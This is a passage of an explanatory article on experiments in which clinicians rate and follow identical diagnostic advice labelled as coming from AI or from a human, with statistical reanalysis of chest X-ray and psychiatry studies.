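# How clinicians and other experts judge identical advice labelled as coming from AI or from a human

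## What an experiment with changed source labels can show

Doctors now get diagnostic suggestions from artificial intelligence (AI) systems as well as from colleagues. One way to find out whether they treat the two alike is a source-label experiment, in which researchers show people identical advice and change only the label that identifies who produced it. Psychologists have run such experiments on ordinary people guessing weights or forecasting pop charts, and medical researchers have run them on physicians reading scans. The results matter to hospitals because experts often express scepticism about AI. A hospital might hope that sceptical doctors check what the AI suggests, but they could simply be reacting to the label.

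*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how practising physicians responded to diagnostic advice on chest X-rays when it was labelled as coming from an AI model or from an experienced colleague. Human experts had in fact written all of the advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower under the AI label, but the researchers detected no effect of the label on how often the radiologists' diagnoses were right. It is odd that they rated the advice lower but were apparently influenced by it just as much, and how to interpret this depends on what the method can measure.

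### Why the advice has to stay the same

If an experiment gave some radiologists the output of a real AI system and others the opinion of a real colleague, the advice would differ in more than its source. The colleague might be right more often, make mistakes on different patients, or write more clearly. If the radiologists then followed the colleague's advice more often, they might have recognised that it was better, so the result would not show a bias against AI.

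In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that earlier studies comparing an algorithm with a human expert, such as a doctor, are hard to interpret. If people follow the doctor more often, it is unclear what to conclude, because we don't know how much weight a single expert's opinion deserves. They therefore held the advice constant. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. Both labels were true, because the estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. Since everyone saw the same number and the labels were assigned at random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from what people inferred from the label.

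Those inferences may be reasonable. People respond to descriptions of human advisers too. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Someone who marks down AI advice may just be guessing that AI is the weaker source. Gaube and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by describing both of their sources as performing on a par with experts at detecting disease and at ruling it out, but the radiologists may not have believed the description.

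Because the researchers write the wrong advice themselves and make it plausible, the experiment cannot show how experts cope with the mistakes that a real AI system makes. Some of those mistakes might look bizarre to a radiologist and be easy to catch, while others might be harder to catch than any mistake a colleague would make.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The label penalty is how much lower people rate identical advice, or how much less they follow it, when it is labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. It is one form of algorithm aversion, the preference for human advice over algorithmic advice of equal or better quality. "Algorithm" here means any mechanical rule for producing a judgement, from a simple statistical formula to a modern AI model.

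The term "algorithm aversion" originally referred more narrowly to losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and then to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Logg and colleagues point out that before seeing any performance, participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. Later writers have nevertheless cited the work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

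Logg and colleagues called the reverse preference algorithm appreciation and found it repeatedly. In the photograph experiment, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of a similar experiment about romantic attraction. On average the academics expected aversion, but the participants had shown appreciation. However, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites earlier work in which judges moved less toward the same information when told it was statistical than when told it was human.

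Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. When Logg and colleagues let people stake their bonus on an algorithm or another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. An experiment that compares an algorithm with participants' own judgement therefore mixes any distrust of algorithms with people's confidence in themselves, whereas a label experiment compares two outside advisers.

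It also matters whether the participants are task experts, meaning people trained in the specific task the advice covers, not just professionals in the field. Emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists, so Gaube and colleagues treated radiologists as the experts and emergency and internal medicine physicians as the less expert group.

### Crossing the label with the correctness of the advice

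An experiment that changes only the label can show that people dislike AI advice, but not whether they have good reason to. Testing that requires some of the advice to be wrong. In the standard two-by-two design, researchers label right and wrong advice as coming from either AI or a human, then compare the four combinations.

Gaube and colleagues showed each physician only one source label, because they feared that someone who saw both might deliberately adjust the ratings to fit an existing opinion of AI. Every physician saw both correct and incorrect advice, and most of it was correct, as one would expect from a system used in a hospital.

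The analysis yields two main effects and an interaction. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how they differ.

| Invented pattern | Human label, right advice | Human label, wrong advice | AI label, right advice | AI label, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all advice | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Penalty on wrong advice only | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The main effect of correctness is the gap between right and wrong advice, averaged over the two labels. It shows whether people can see that some of the advice is worse, whoever they think wrote it. The main effect of the label is the gap between advice labelled human and advice labelled AI, averaged over right and wrong advice. This gap, the label penalty, is 0.6 points in both rows of the table.

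Yet the rows describe very different people. In the upper row, the AI label lowers the advice's score by 0.6 points whether the advice is right or wrong. In the lower row, the label doesn't change the score of right advice but lowers the score of wrong advice by 1.2 points, which is roughly what one would expect if it had prompted people to look harder at the content. A label penalty alone, however large, is not evidence that people checked the advice. The interaction captures the difference between the rows. It is the penalty on wrong advice minus the penalty on right advice, which is zero in the upper row and 1.2 in the lower.

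Effects on decisions need more careful interpretation, because they depend on how the researchers score the decisions. Reliance is what a person does with advice (accepting it, rejecting it or moving toward it), as distinct from how the person rates it, and over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. Suppose that physicians accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice under a human label, and that an AI label lowers both figures by ten percentage points. If the researchers count acceptances, they will find a main effect of the label. If they count correct diagnoses, and assume that anyone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on cases with right advice and rises from 50% to 60% on cases with wrong advice. With equal weight on the two kinds of case, average accuracy is 70% under either label. The AI label has made the physicians less willing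 to accept advice, but its effect on accuracy appears only in the interaction between the label and whether the advice is right. A report that the label had no main effect on diagnostic accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the label changed behaviour. To find out, one has to look at the interaction as well, or use signal detection measures, which separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general readiness to accept advice.

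### Recording a first judgement before the advice

Another problem with counting acceptances is that a radiologist who has already seen pneumonia on the film will agree with a suggestion of pneumonia without relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. Reliance is undefined when the two recommendations agree.

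To find the cases where they differ, researchers often use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant (the "judge") gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer that may or may not differ from the first. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the combinations in which exactly one of the first judgement and the advice is right have these names:

| First judgement | Advice | What the person does | Name |
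|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Over-reliance here means giving up a right answer to accept wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues showed the advice together with the case, so their experiment can measure only how often participants accepted wrong advice, including radiologists who would have made the same mistake without it. Blaming the advice for all these errors would overstate its harm. This problem affects the comparison between labels much less, because random assignment should spread such radiologists about evenly over the two groups.

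Asking participants for a first judgement may not always be better. Gaube and colleagues wanted to study physicians who see the advice before forming a view, and they note that verifying a proposed answer is a different task from producing one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found one that compared the two orders. In that study, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI recommendation before making their own assessment. Most of the wider literature asks for the first judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. It counted 20 that took the decision in steps and 4 that presented the advice alongside the task (the categories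 can overlap). It also counted 20 that used novices, so conclusions from this work do not automatically carry over to radiologists.

### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, a first answer allows a finer measure than accept or reject. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

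Suppose a participant first estimates 100, reads advice of 140 and settles on 110. The participant has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and we can't measure the advice's influence, just as we can't when a radiologist agrees with advice that matches their existing view. People sometimes move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives values below 0 or above 1. Logg and colleagues reset these to 0 and 1.

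How much weight people should give advice depends on how good the adviser is. With a single adviser about as good as oneself, it is usually best to average the two estimates, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only about 30% of the way toward it. Giving advice more weight helps only if the advice is good enough. In the photograph experiment, the man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163, so participants who moved further toward it were more accurate. The same movement toward bad advice would have made their estimates worse.

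*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an earlier warning that a mean weight of advice can conceal a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.25 might describe a group in which everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, or one in which a quarter of the people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. This difference matters when studying whether people check advice.

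Many clinical judgements, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or a broken rib, are not numbers, so researchers cannot measure how far a person moved towards the advice. Instead, they count how often people switch from their first answer to the advised one, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists as the "switch fraction", or they measure simple agreement with the advice. Of the 18 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that measured what clinicians did with the advice, 8 used agreement, 5 used switching on a yes-or-no decision and only 2 used weight of advice, for quantities such as a drug dose.

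### Ratings and decisions as separate outcomes

None of these behavioural measures records what people think of the advice. Researchers measure that with an advice quality rating, usually an average of answers to questions on agreement, usefulness and trust. Some of the literature has blurred such ratings with measures of behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe two experiments that both set out to measure trust in an algorithm, one by counting how often people followed its predictions and the other by questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, that the link between them is only probabilistic, and that a researcher who measures one can easily draw false conclusions about the other. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system.

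Researchers can ask whether a source label changes what experts say about advice and whether it changes what they do with it. The answer to one question does not give the answer to the other, and few medical studies allow readers to compare the two. Jackson and colleagues found 20 that measured clinicians' attitudes, 18 that measured their actions and 33 that measured their performance, but only 5 that measured all three.

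## The 2021 chest X-ray experiment with physicians

Gaube and colleagues recruited participants by emailing staff and residents (doctors still in specialist training) at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Of the 265 physicians, 138 were radiologists, the task experts. The other 127 worked in internal medicine (80) or emergency medicine (47). The researchers had registered in advance a plan to analyse the radiologists and the other physicians separately.

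### The cases and the advice

The eight X-rays came from the open MIMIC Chest X-ray database. Three radiologists proposed cases, and the team chose the final eight with a senior radiologist. The cases varied in difficulty, and some tested known weaknesses in how doctors read chest X-rays, such as often missing disease at the very top of the lungs or behind the heart.

Each case came with a short patient history and a piece of advice, either right or wrong, which gave findings (what the image shows) and a primary diagnosis. For the wrong advice, the team supplied plausible findings that would support the wrong diagnosis. Six more radiologists, with different amounts of experience, helped the team make sure that all the advice was plausible. Participants therefore couldn't expect to spot wrong advice by its carelessness or contradictions, and had to compare it with the X-ray.

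Every participant read all eight cases in random order, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. The two cases with wrong advice were chosen at random for each participant, so a difference in results between right and wrong advice can't be explained by some X-rays being harder than others.

Before the first case, participants read a description of the source. For one group, it attributed the findings and diagnoses to "CHEST-AI, a well-trained, deep-learning-based artificial intelligence (AI) model". For the other, it attributed them to "Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist". The rest of the description was identical and said that the source had "a performance record (regarding diagnostic sensitivity and specificity)" that was "on par with experts in the field". Sensitivity is the share of sick patients correctly identified as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients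 correctly identified as healthy.

Both sources were fictitious, and their descriptions differed in slightly more than the words "AI" and "human". The AI was a product the physicians had never heard of, while the human was a named colleague, Dr. Johnson, so they may have found the claim of expert performance easier to believe about him.

Participants could open each X-ray in a separate viewer with the tools radiologists normally use, such as zoom and contrast adjustment. They had to try the viewer on a sample image before they started.

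### The questions and the scoring

Six questions followed each case. Four of them made up the advice quality rating, and participants answered them on a scale from 1 to 7:

- "How much do you agree with the findings?"
- "How useful are the findings to you for making a diagnosis?"
- "How much do you trust [source of advice]?"
- "Would you consult [source of advice] in the future?"

The questions on agreement and usefulness concern the advice on the X-ray in front of the physician, while those on trust and future use concern the adviser. A radiologist who agreed completely with CHEST-AI's findings on an X-ray, but disliked the idea of consulting software, would still have lowered the average rating. The four answers did tend to go together. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who give a high answer to one question also give high answers to the others, was at least 0.89. That justifies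 averaging the answers, but it doesn't show that the label shifted all four by the same amount, so the penalty could be mostly about the adviser.

In the fifth question, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed with the advised diagnosis. Participants could agree, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and give an alternative. If the advice was right, both kinds of agreement counted as a correct diagnosis and disagreement as an error. If the advice was wrong, agreement counted as an error and disagreement as correct.

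So a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis was marked correct even if their own diagnosis was also wrong. The reported "diagnostic accuracy" on cases with wrong advice is an upper limit on how often participants found the true diagnosis. The scoring works better for studying over-reliance, because it measures how often participants accepted wrong advice.

The sixth question asked participants how confident they were in their diagnosis, again from 1 to 7. A diagram in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a blog post by the research team, places the rating of the advice before the diagnosis. Radiologists had therefore just rated how much they agreed with the findings when they had to accept or reject the diagnosis. This order would probably bring ratings and decisions closer together, since people like to be consistent.

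### How the physicians rated the advice

The radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice on the 7-point scale. They rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labelled as coming from AI (p = 0.001, the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect). The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 0.24 to 0.82 points (calculated from the published standard error).

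The interaction between the label and the correctness of the advice was −0.15 and not significant (p = 0.368). The meaning of this number depends on how the researchers coded their categories. Researchers often code one category of each variable as 0 (the baseline) and the other as 1. With that coding, the coefficient for the label is the label's effect on the baseline kind of advice only, and the interaction is how much that effect changes for the other kind.

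Judging by the standard errors, Gaube and colleagues appear to have coded their categories this way. For radiologists' ratings, the standard error is 0.17 for the interaction and 0.12 for the effect of wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.4. This coding should give about that ratio (the square root of 2), whereas the ratio would be 2 if the effect of wrong advice were an average over the two labels. The baseline for ratings must be right advice with the AI label, because the coefficient is negative for correctness and positive for the label. The ratings then break down as follows, in points on the 7-point scale.

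| Difference in rating, calculated from the coefficients | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of human label, right advice | −0.53 | −0.22 |
| AI label instead of human label, wrong advice | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| Wrong advice instead of right advice, AI label | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Wrong advice instead of right advice, human label | −1.15 | −0.52 |

Radiologists discounted AI-labelled advice indiscriminately, lowering their ratings by roughly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. The penalty was slightly smaller for wrong advice. The interval for the extra penalty on wrong advice runs from −0.48 to 0.18 points, so a large extra penalty would be hard to reconcile with the data. This suggests that the AI label did not prompt radiologists to look harder at the advice, since closer scrutiny should have lowered their ratings of wrong advice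 more. They did look at the content, rating wrong advice at least a full point lower than right advice under either label.

The penalty on correct advice may not be very robust either. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the label comparison using only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Radiologists' ratings under the two labels differed by just 0.02 points.

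In the 2021 experiment, radiologists rated advice significantly lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the difference was not significant among internal and emergency physicians (0.22 points, p = 0.165). The common summary that "clinicians rated AI advice lower" is therefore wrong for this experiment.

The other physicians may also have penalised the AI label. The interval for their penalty runs from −0.09 to 0.53 points, so the true penalty might be zero or as large as the radiologists'. The two groups' penalties differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 (calculated from the published standard errors, treating the groups as independent), which gives a p-value of about 0.16. The experiment shows a penalty among task experts, but it offers only weak evidence that they penalise the AI label more than other physicians do.

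The content of the advice affected radiologists' ratings more than those of the other physicians. When the advice was labelled as coming from AI, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. This difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. One would expect it if radiologists are better at recognising a wrong reading of an X-ray.

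### How often the physicians followed wrong advice

Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists performed 40.10 percentage points better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.53 points better. They also report that 27.54% of radiologists and 41.73% of the other physicians followed wrong advice both times, while 28.26% and 17.32%, respectively, rejected it both times. Since everyone received exactly two pieces of wrong advice, these shares are enough to calculate how often wrong advice misled the physicians overall.

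Of the 138 radiologists, 38 (27.54%) followed wrong advice twice and 39 (28.26%) never did, so the remaining 61 must have followed it once. Together they followed it in 2 × 38 + 61 = 137 of 276 cases, or 50%. Of the 127 other physicians, 53 followed wrong advice twice, 22 never did and 52 did so once. They followed it in 2 × 53 + 52 = 158 of 254 cases, or 62%. Adding the reported differences in accuracy gives the figures for right advice.

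| Arithmetic from the published shares | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 749 of 828 (90%) | 574 of 762 (75%) |
| Accepted wrong advice | 137 of 276 (50%) | 158 of 254 (62%) |
| Accepted any advice | 886 of 1,104 (80%) | 732 of 1,016 (72%) |

The table shows that radiologists accepted right advice 41 points more often than wrong advice, while for the other physicians the gap was only 13 points. The headline differences in accuracy, 40 and 38 points, are similar because of the scoring. Accuracy with wrong advice is 100% minus the share of wrong advice that people accept, so the difference in accuracy equals the two acceptance rates added together, minus 100. For radiologists that is 90.5 + 49.6 − 100 = 40.1. This difference rises whenever people accept more advice, right or wrong, so it measures how readily they agree and is a poor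 measure of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

The researchers write that participants tended to agree with the advice, especially physicians with less task expertise. The counts support this difference between the groups only for wrong advice. Over all eight cases, the less expert physicians agreed less often than the radiologists, because they rejected a quarter of the right advice.

*Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, a newsletter article about the experiment, reports that 27% of radiologists and 41% of the other physicians made an incorrect diagnosis when they received inaccurate advice. Those figures count only the physicians who did so both times. Nearly 72% of radiologists and 83% of the others followed wrong advice at least once, so the article makes wrong advice seem much less dangerous than the experiment found it to be.

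Gaube and colleagues call physicians who always rejected wrong advice "critical" performers and those who never did "susceptible" performers, and they conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible. This is hard to establish with only two pieces of wrong advice per person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would accept both, 25% neither and 50% one. The actual shares were 28%, 28% and 44%. For the other physicians, an equal 62% chance would produce about 39%, 14% and 47%, and the actual shares were 42%, 17% and 41%. In both groups, slightly more people than expected accepted both or neither, but a chi-squared test does not reject the equal-chance model (p of about 0.17 for the radiologists and 0.14 for the others). Some physicians may well be more gullible than others, but this experiment couldn't identify them reliably,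 which may partly explain why none of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

Results also varied by X-ray. Both groups did relatively well on one case whichever advice they received, and did poorly on another even with correct advice, possibly because they mistook overlapping ribs for a nodule (a small round spot on the lung). Whether the advice was correct made a large difference on two cases in which the disease lay in an area that doctors often overlook. The researchers suggest that over-reliance may be a particular risk in such cases. Physicians who don't know to check an area, such as behind the heart, have no reason to doubt advice that leaves it out.

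Physicians were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, and the researchers note that those who relied on inaccurate advice felt less sure of it. So at least some of them had doubts they didn't act on.

### Whether the AI label changed how often wrong advice misled them

The researchers detected no effect of the label on diagnoses, and later papers have restated this more or less strongly. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, write that the experiment "found no difference in clinicians' accuracy". Gaube and colleagues, who ran the experiment, went further in their 2023 paper, citing it as evidence that people who rate AI advice lower still follow both sources "to the same degree". This would mean that wrong advice misled the radiologists equally often under either label, which the published numbers don't establish.

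The numbers come from a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct diagnosis (the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong). For radiologists, the coefficient for the label is 0.32 (standard error 0.24, p = 0.183), and the coefficient for the interaction between the label and the correctness of the advice is −0.29 (p = 0.394).

The coefficient for the correctness of the advice is positive here but was negative in the regression on ratings, so the researchers must have switched the baseline from right advice to wrong advice. If they otherwise coded the categories in the same way, as the standard errors again suggest, the label's estimated effect is 0.32 when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the estimate is 0.32 − 0.29 = 0.03, which is close to zero.

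A coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.38 (e^0.32), meaning the radiologists' odds of rejecting wrong advice were about 1.38 times as high under one label as under the other. The 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.20, includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the researchers were right to report no significant effect.

Odds ratios are hard to picture, but because the radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice overall, the conversion to percentages is fairly simple. An odds ratio of 1.38 means that they rejected roughly 54% of wrong advice under one label and 46% under the other, a gap of 8 percentage points. At the upper end of the interval the gap would be nearly 20 points. At the lower end it would be about 4 points in the opposite direction. (These conversions are rough, because they ignore differences between individual radiologists, which the regression takes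 into account.)

The experiment can't exclude the possibility that one label causes radiologists to accept wrong advice in 60% of cases and the other in 40%, a difference any hospital would want to know about. With a standard error of 0.24, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the true odds ratio was at least about 2, which corresponds to a gap of around 17 points. To show that the labels mislead equally often, researchers would need to decide in advance which gap is too small to matter, perhaps 5 points, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin.

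The direction of the 8-point gap is also uncertain, because the regression table doesn't show which label is the baseline. In the regression on ratings, it was the AI label. If that also holds for diagnoses, radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower than human-labelled advice but were somewhat worse at rejecting it when it was wrong. But the researchers switched the baseline for the correctness of the advice between the two regressions, and they may have switched the baseline for the label too. In that case, radiologists rejected slightly more of the wrong advice under the AI label, which would be weak evidence that their scepticism helped. The team has posted its data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so counting how often radiologists accepted wrong advice under each label would settle the question.

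The results for the internal and emergency physicians make equality look even less likely. Their coefficient for the label is 0.31, with a smaller standard error of 0.18 (p = 0.081), which gives an odds ratio of 1.36 and an interval from 0.96 to 1.94. If the baseline is the same as for the radiologists, as one would expect within a single table, the estimated effects for both groups are in the same direction and almost the same size. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an odds ratio of about 1.37 and an interval from 1.03 to 1.81 (arithmetic), which just excludes 1. This shouldn't count as a discovery, since the researchers had committed to separate analyses and the result depends on an inference about the coding, but it is a good reason not to say that the label had no effect.

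Under the label where these less expert physicians rejected more of the wrong advice, they also accepted somewhat less of the right advice (0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20). That would suggest they were more reluctant to accept advice in general under that label, rather than better at finding the mistakes. However, the interaction wasn't significant (p = 0.105), so this could easily be noise.

The researchers suggest two explanations for why the lower ratings came without a detectable difference in diagnoses. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or the ratings may not have reflected the physicians' real attitudes. Both explanations assume that the label didn't affect decisions, but it may have done so in an experiment too small to show it.

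### Limits of the design

The most serious gap is that no group read the X-rays without advice. The figures of 50% and 62% therefore include an unknown number of cases in which the physician would have erred anyway, particularly on the X-rays that exploit known blind spots. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) makes a related point, that the experiment doesn't show clinicians abandoning an intuition measured beforehand. Comparing right and wrong advice on the same X-rays does show that the advice had an influence, but not how much of that influence came from wrong advice causing errors and how much from right advice preventing them.

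The sample was also small for the most important decisions. Only 530 of the 2,120 diagnoses followed wrong advice, and the comparison between labels for radiologists uses 276 of those, or about 138 per label if the two groups were about equal in size. The study used only eight cases, and results on so few X-rays may not carry over to the range of images a radiologist sees in a year. The researchers kept the number low so that enough physicians would finish.

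The researchers told participants that the study would take about 10 to 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes, a physician would have had less than two minutes for each X-ray, including reading the history and advice and answering six questions. A physician in a hurry has a stronger reason to accept the advice and move on. The researchers acknowledge that the online format may have made participants less careful or more reliant on the advice, but they point out that some physicians (13% of radiologists and 4% of the others) got every case right. This shows that a careful reader could do the task, but not that most participants were careful. The answers also didn't affect any patient's health, and the only compensation was entry in a raffle.

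Most participants were early in their careers. About 68% of the radiologists were between 25 and 34 years old. They averaged 7.2 years of experience (standard deviation 8.1), with a few veterans raising the average. More experienced radiologists were more accurate in this experiment (p = 0.003), so a more senior group might have rejected more of the wrong advice. The researchers controlled for experience in their regressions, which helps make the comparison between labels fair but can't show how a department of senior radiologists would respond to either label.

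## Later experiments in which clinicians rated advice under an AI or a human label

Because the 2021 X-ray experiment tested a single task and averaged four questions into its rating of advice quality, it couldn't show whether clinicians in other fields also mark down AI advice or which of their opinions the label changes. A later experiment with psychiatrists gives some evidence on both.

### Psychiatrists and a fictional patient

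Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, recruited 83 psychiatrists, 48 of them residents. Most worked at one large psychiatric hospital in Canada. The psychiatrists read notes from four clinic visits by a fictional patient, Jane Smith, who had moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. Each note came with a dashboard that contained a summary of the note and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told 42 of the psychiatrists, chosen at random, that AI had generated the summaries and recommendations, and told the other 41 that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them.

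Some of this material was deliberately wrong. The wrong recommendations went against clinical guidelines, and the wrong summaries contained irrelevant details in place of important ones. Everyone saw the visits in the same order.

| Visit | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right: continue the current medication |
| 2 | Right | Wrong: lower the dose, although the medication was helping |
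| 3 | Wrong: leaves out side effects and major sources of stress | Right: prescribe a drug for the side effects |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

After each visit, the psychiatrists rated the summary from 1 to 5 on its accuracy, its usefulness, how much of the important information it captured, and how confident they would feel using it in practice. For the recommendation, they rated their agreement and their confidence that it suited the patient. The researchers averaged the summary ratings and the recommendation ratings separately. They expected the AI label to raise the ratings, because clinicians in earlier interview studies had spoken well of AI tools, but the label lowered them.

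| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Human label | AI label | Label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, right and wrong together | 3.48 | 3.07 | 0.41 |
| Right recommendations | 3.61 | 3.13 | 0.48 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.86 | 1.75 | 0.11 |

The AI label lowered ratings of the summaries by almost the same amount whether the summary was right or wrong (interaction −0.016, p = 0.914), as it had among the radiologists in 2021. The psychiatrists rated right summaries higher than wrong ones (3.60 versus 2.95 on average), but the AI label didn't make them any better at telling the two apart.

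The psychiatrists rated right recommendations 0.48 points lower when they thought AI had produced them (p = 0.003). The penalty on wrong recommendations was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.486). If the AI label had made the psychiatrists examine the advice more closely, one would expect the penalty to be larger on wrong recommendations than on right ones. The difference between the two penalties was not quite significant (p = 0.079), and the 95% interval for the penalty on wrong recommendations minus the penalty on right ones runs from −0.78 to 0.04 points. The paper reports 0.48 as the effect of the source on recommendations in general, but that coefficient is the penalty on right recommendations alone. Averaged over right and wrong recommendations, the penalty is 0.29 points (2.73 against 2.44).

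The small penalty on wrong recommendations is hard to interpret because of a floor effect. The scale stops at 1, and wrong recommendations already averaged 1.86 under the human label, so many psychiatrists must have given scores that could hardly go lower. Right recommendations averaged 2.61 points above the bottom of the scale under the human label and lost 18% of that distance under the AI label. Wrong recommendations averaged 0.86 points above the bottom and lost 13%, so the two penalties are not very different in proportion. The summaries are better evidence here because even the wrong ones scored well above the floor.

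### Whether the psychiatrists used a rule of thumb

Maslej and colleagues also analysed each question separately. The AI label lowered ratings most for the usefulness of the summary, agreement with the recommendation, and confidence in using either. It lowered ratings of the summary's accuracy less, and had no significant effect on ratings of how much important information the summary captured.

Their interpretation relies on dual-process theory, the idea that people think quickly and intuitively unless something makes them think carefully. To judge whether a summary is complete, a psychiatrist has to compare it with the full note, and then has little need to consider who wrote it. Judging usefulness doesn't require that comparison, so the psychiatrist can rely on a general belief that AI is worse at such tasks. The same theory is often used to explain why people trust AI too much, but here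 the mental shortcut would have lowered the ratings of summaries labelled as AI.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), lay readers similarly rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic under an AI label. They found it no harder to understand, which people can judge just by reading the text.

I think there is another plausible explanation for the usefulness ratings, which doesn't require anyone to have been thinking lazily.

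A psychiatrist would use a summary to avoid reading the whole note, so its usefulness depends on how often its author, whether AI or human, leaves something out. A reader can't judge that from one summary, so someone who doubts AI's general reliability could check this summary thoroughly, find it accurate, and still reasonably call it less useful.

This explanation works less well for the recommendations. Psychiatrists who had read the note and knew the guidelines had enough information to judge whether to continue Jane's medication, yet they agreed less with continuing it when they thought AI had suggested it. This is the experiment's best evidence that they used a rule of thumb. But the researchers didn't plan the question-by-question analysis as a main test and didn't adjust it for the number of comparisons. Also, finding a significant effect on one question but not on another doesn't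 prove that the two effects differ.

Maslej and colleagues suggest that the wrong recommendations prompted a deeper review, which would explain why the label mattered less for them. A further problem with this theory is that a psychiatrist can't know a recommendation deserves a deeper review before noticing that something is wrong with it. Perhaps a suggestion to cut the dose of a drug that is working is jarring enough to trigger careful thought. In that case the mistakes were easy to spot, and the result wouldn't carry over to plausible errors like those in the X-ray experiments.

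### The human was the patient's own psychiatrist

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the human is Jane's own psychiatrist, who has met her, has presumably talked to her for hours, and may know things that never reached the notes. Readers who trust the psychiatrist's recommendation more than the software's may be responding to that extra knowledge. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed a human with only the information the AI had, such as a psychiatrist who had read the notes but never met Jane. They acknowledge that the treating psychiatrist's expertise "would not be accessible to AI".

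The gap may also reflect politeness, if psychiatrists dislike criticising a colleague's work and so rate the human's advice generously. Maslej and colleagues reasoned that residents would feel this pressure more than senior doctors, but they found no sign that the label affected the two groups differently. However, the test was imprecise with 83 participants, and senior doctors may be just as polite about each other's work.

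Among psychiatrists who saw the AI label, those who said they knew more about AI tended to rate the summaries lower. However, only four of them rated their familiarity above the middle of the five-point scale, so this is weak evidence about psychiatrists who know AI well.

Participants did not have to choose a treatment for Jane, so the experiment can't show whether the lower ratings would have protected anyone from bad advice. Maslej and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives reason to doubt that they would have, in which psychiatrists rated wrong antidepressant recommendations as less useful but still chose worse treatments after seeing them.

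### Chest X-rays again, with only right advice

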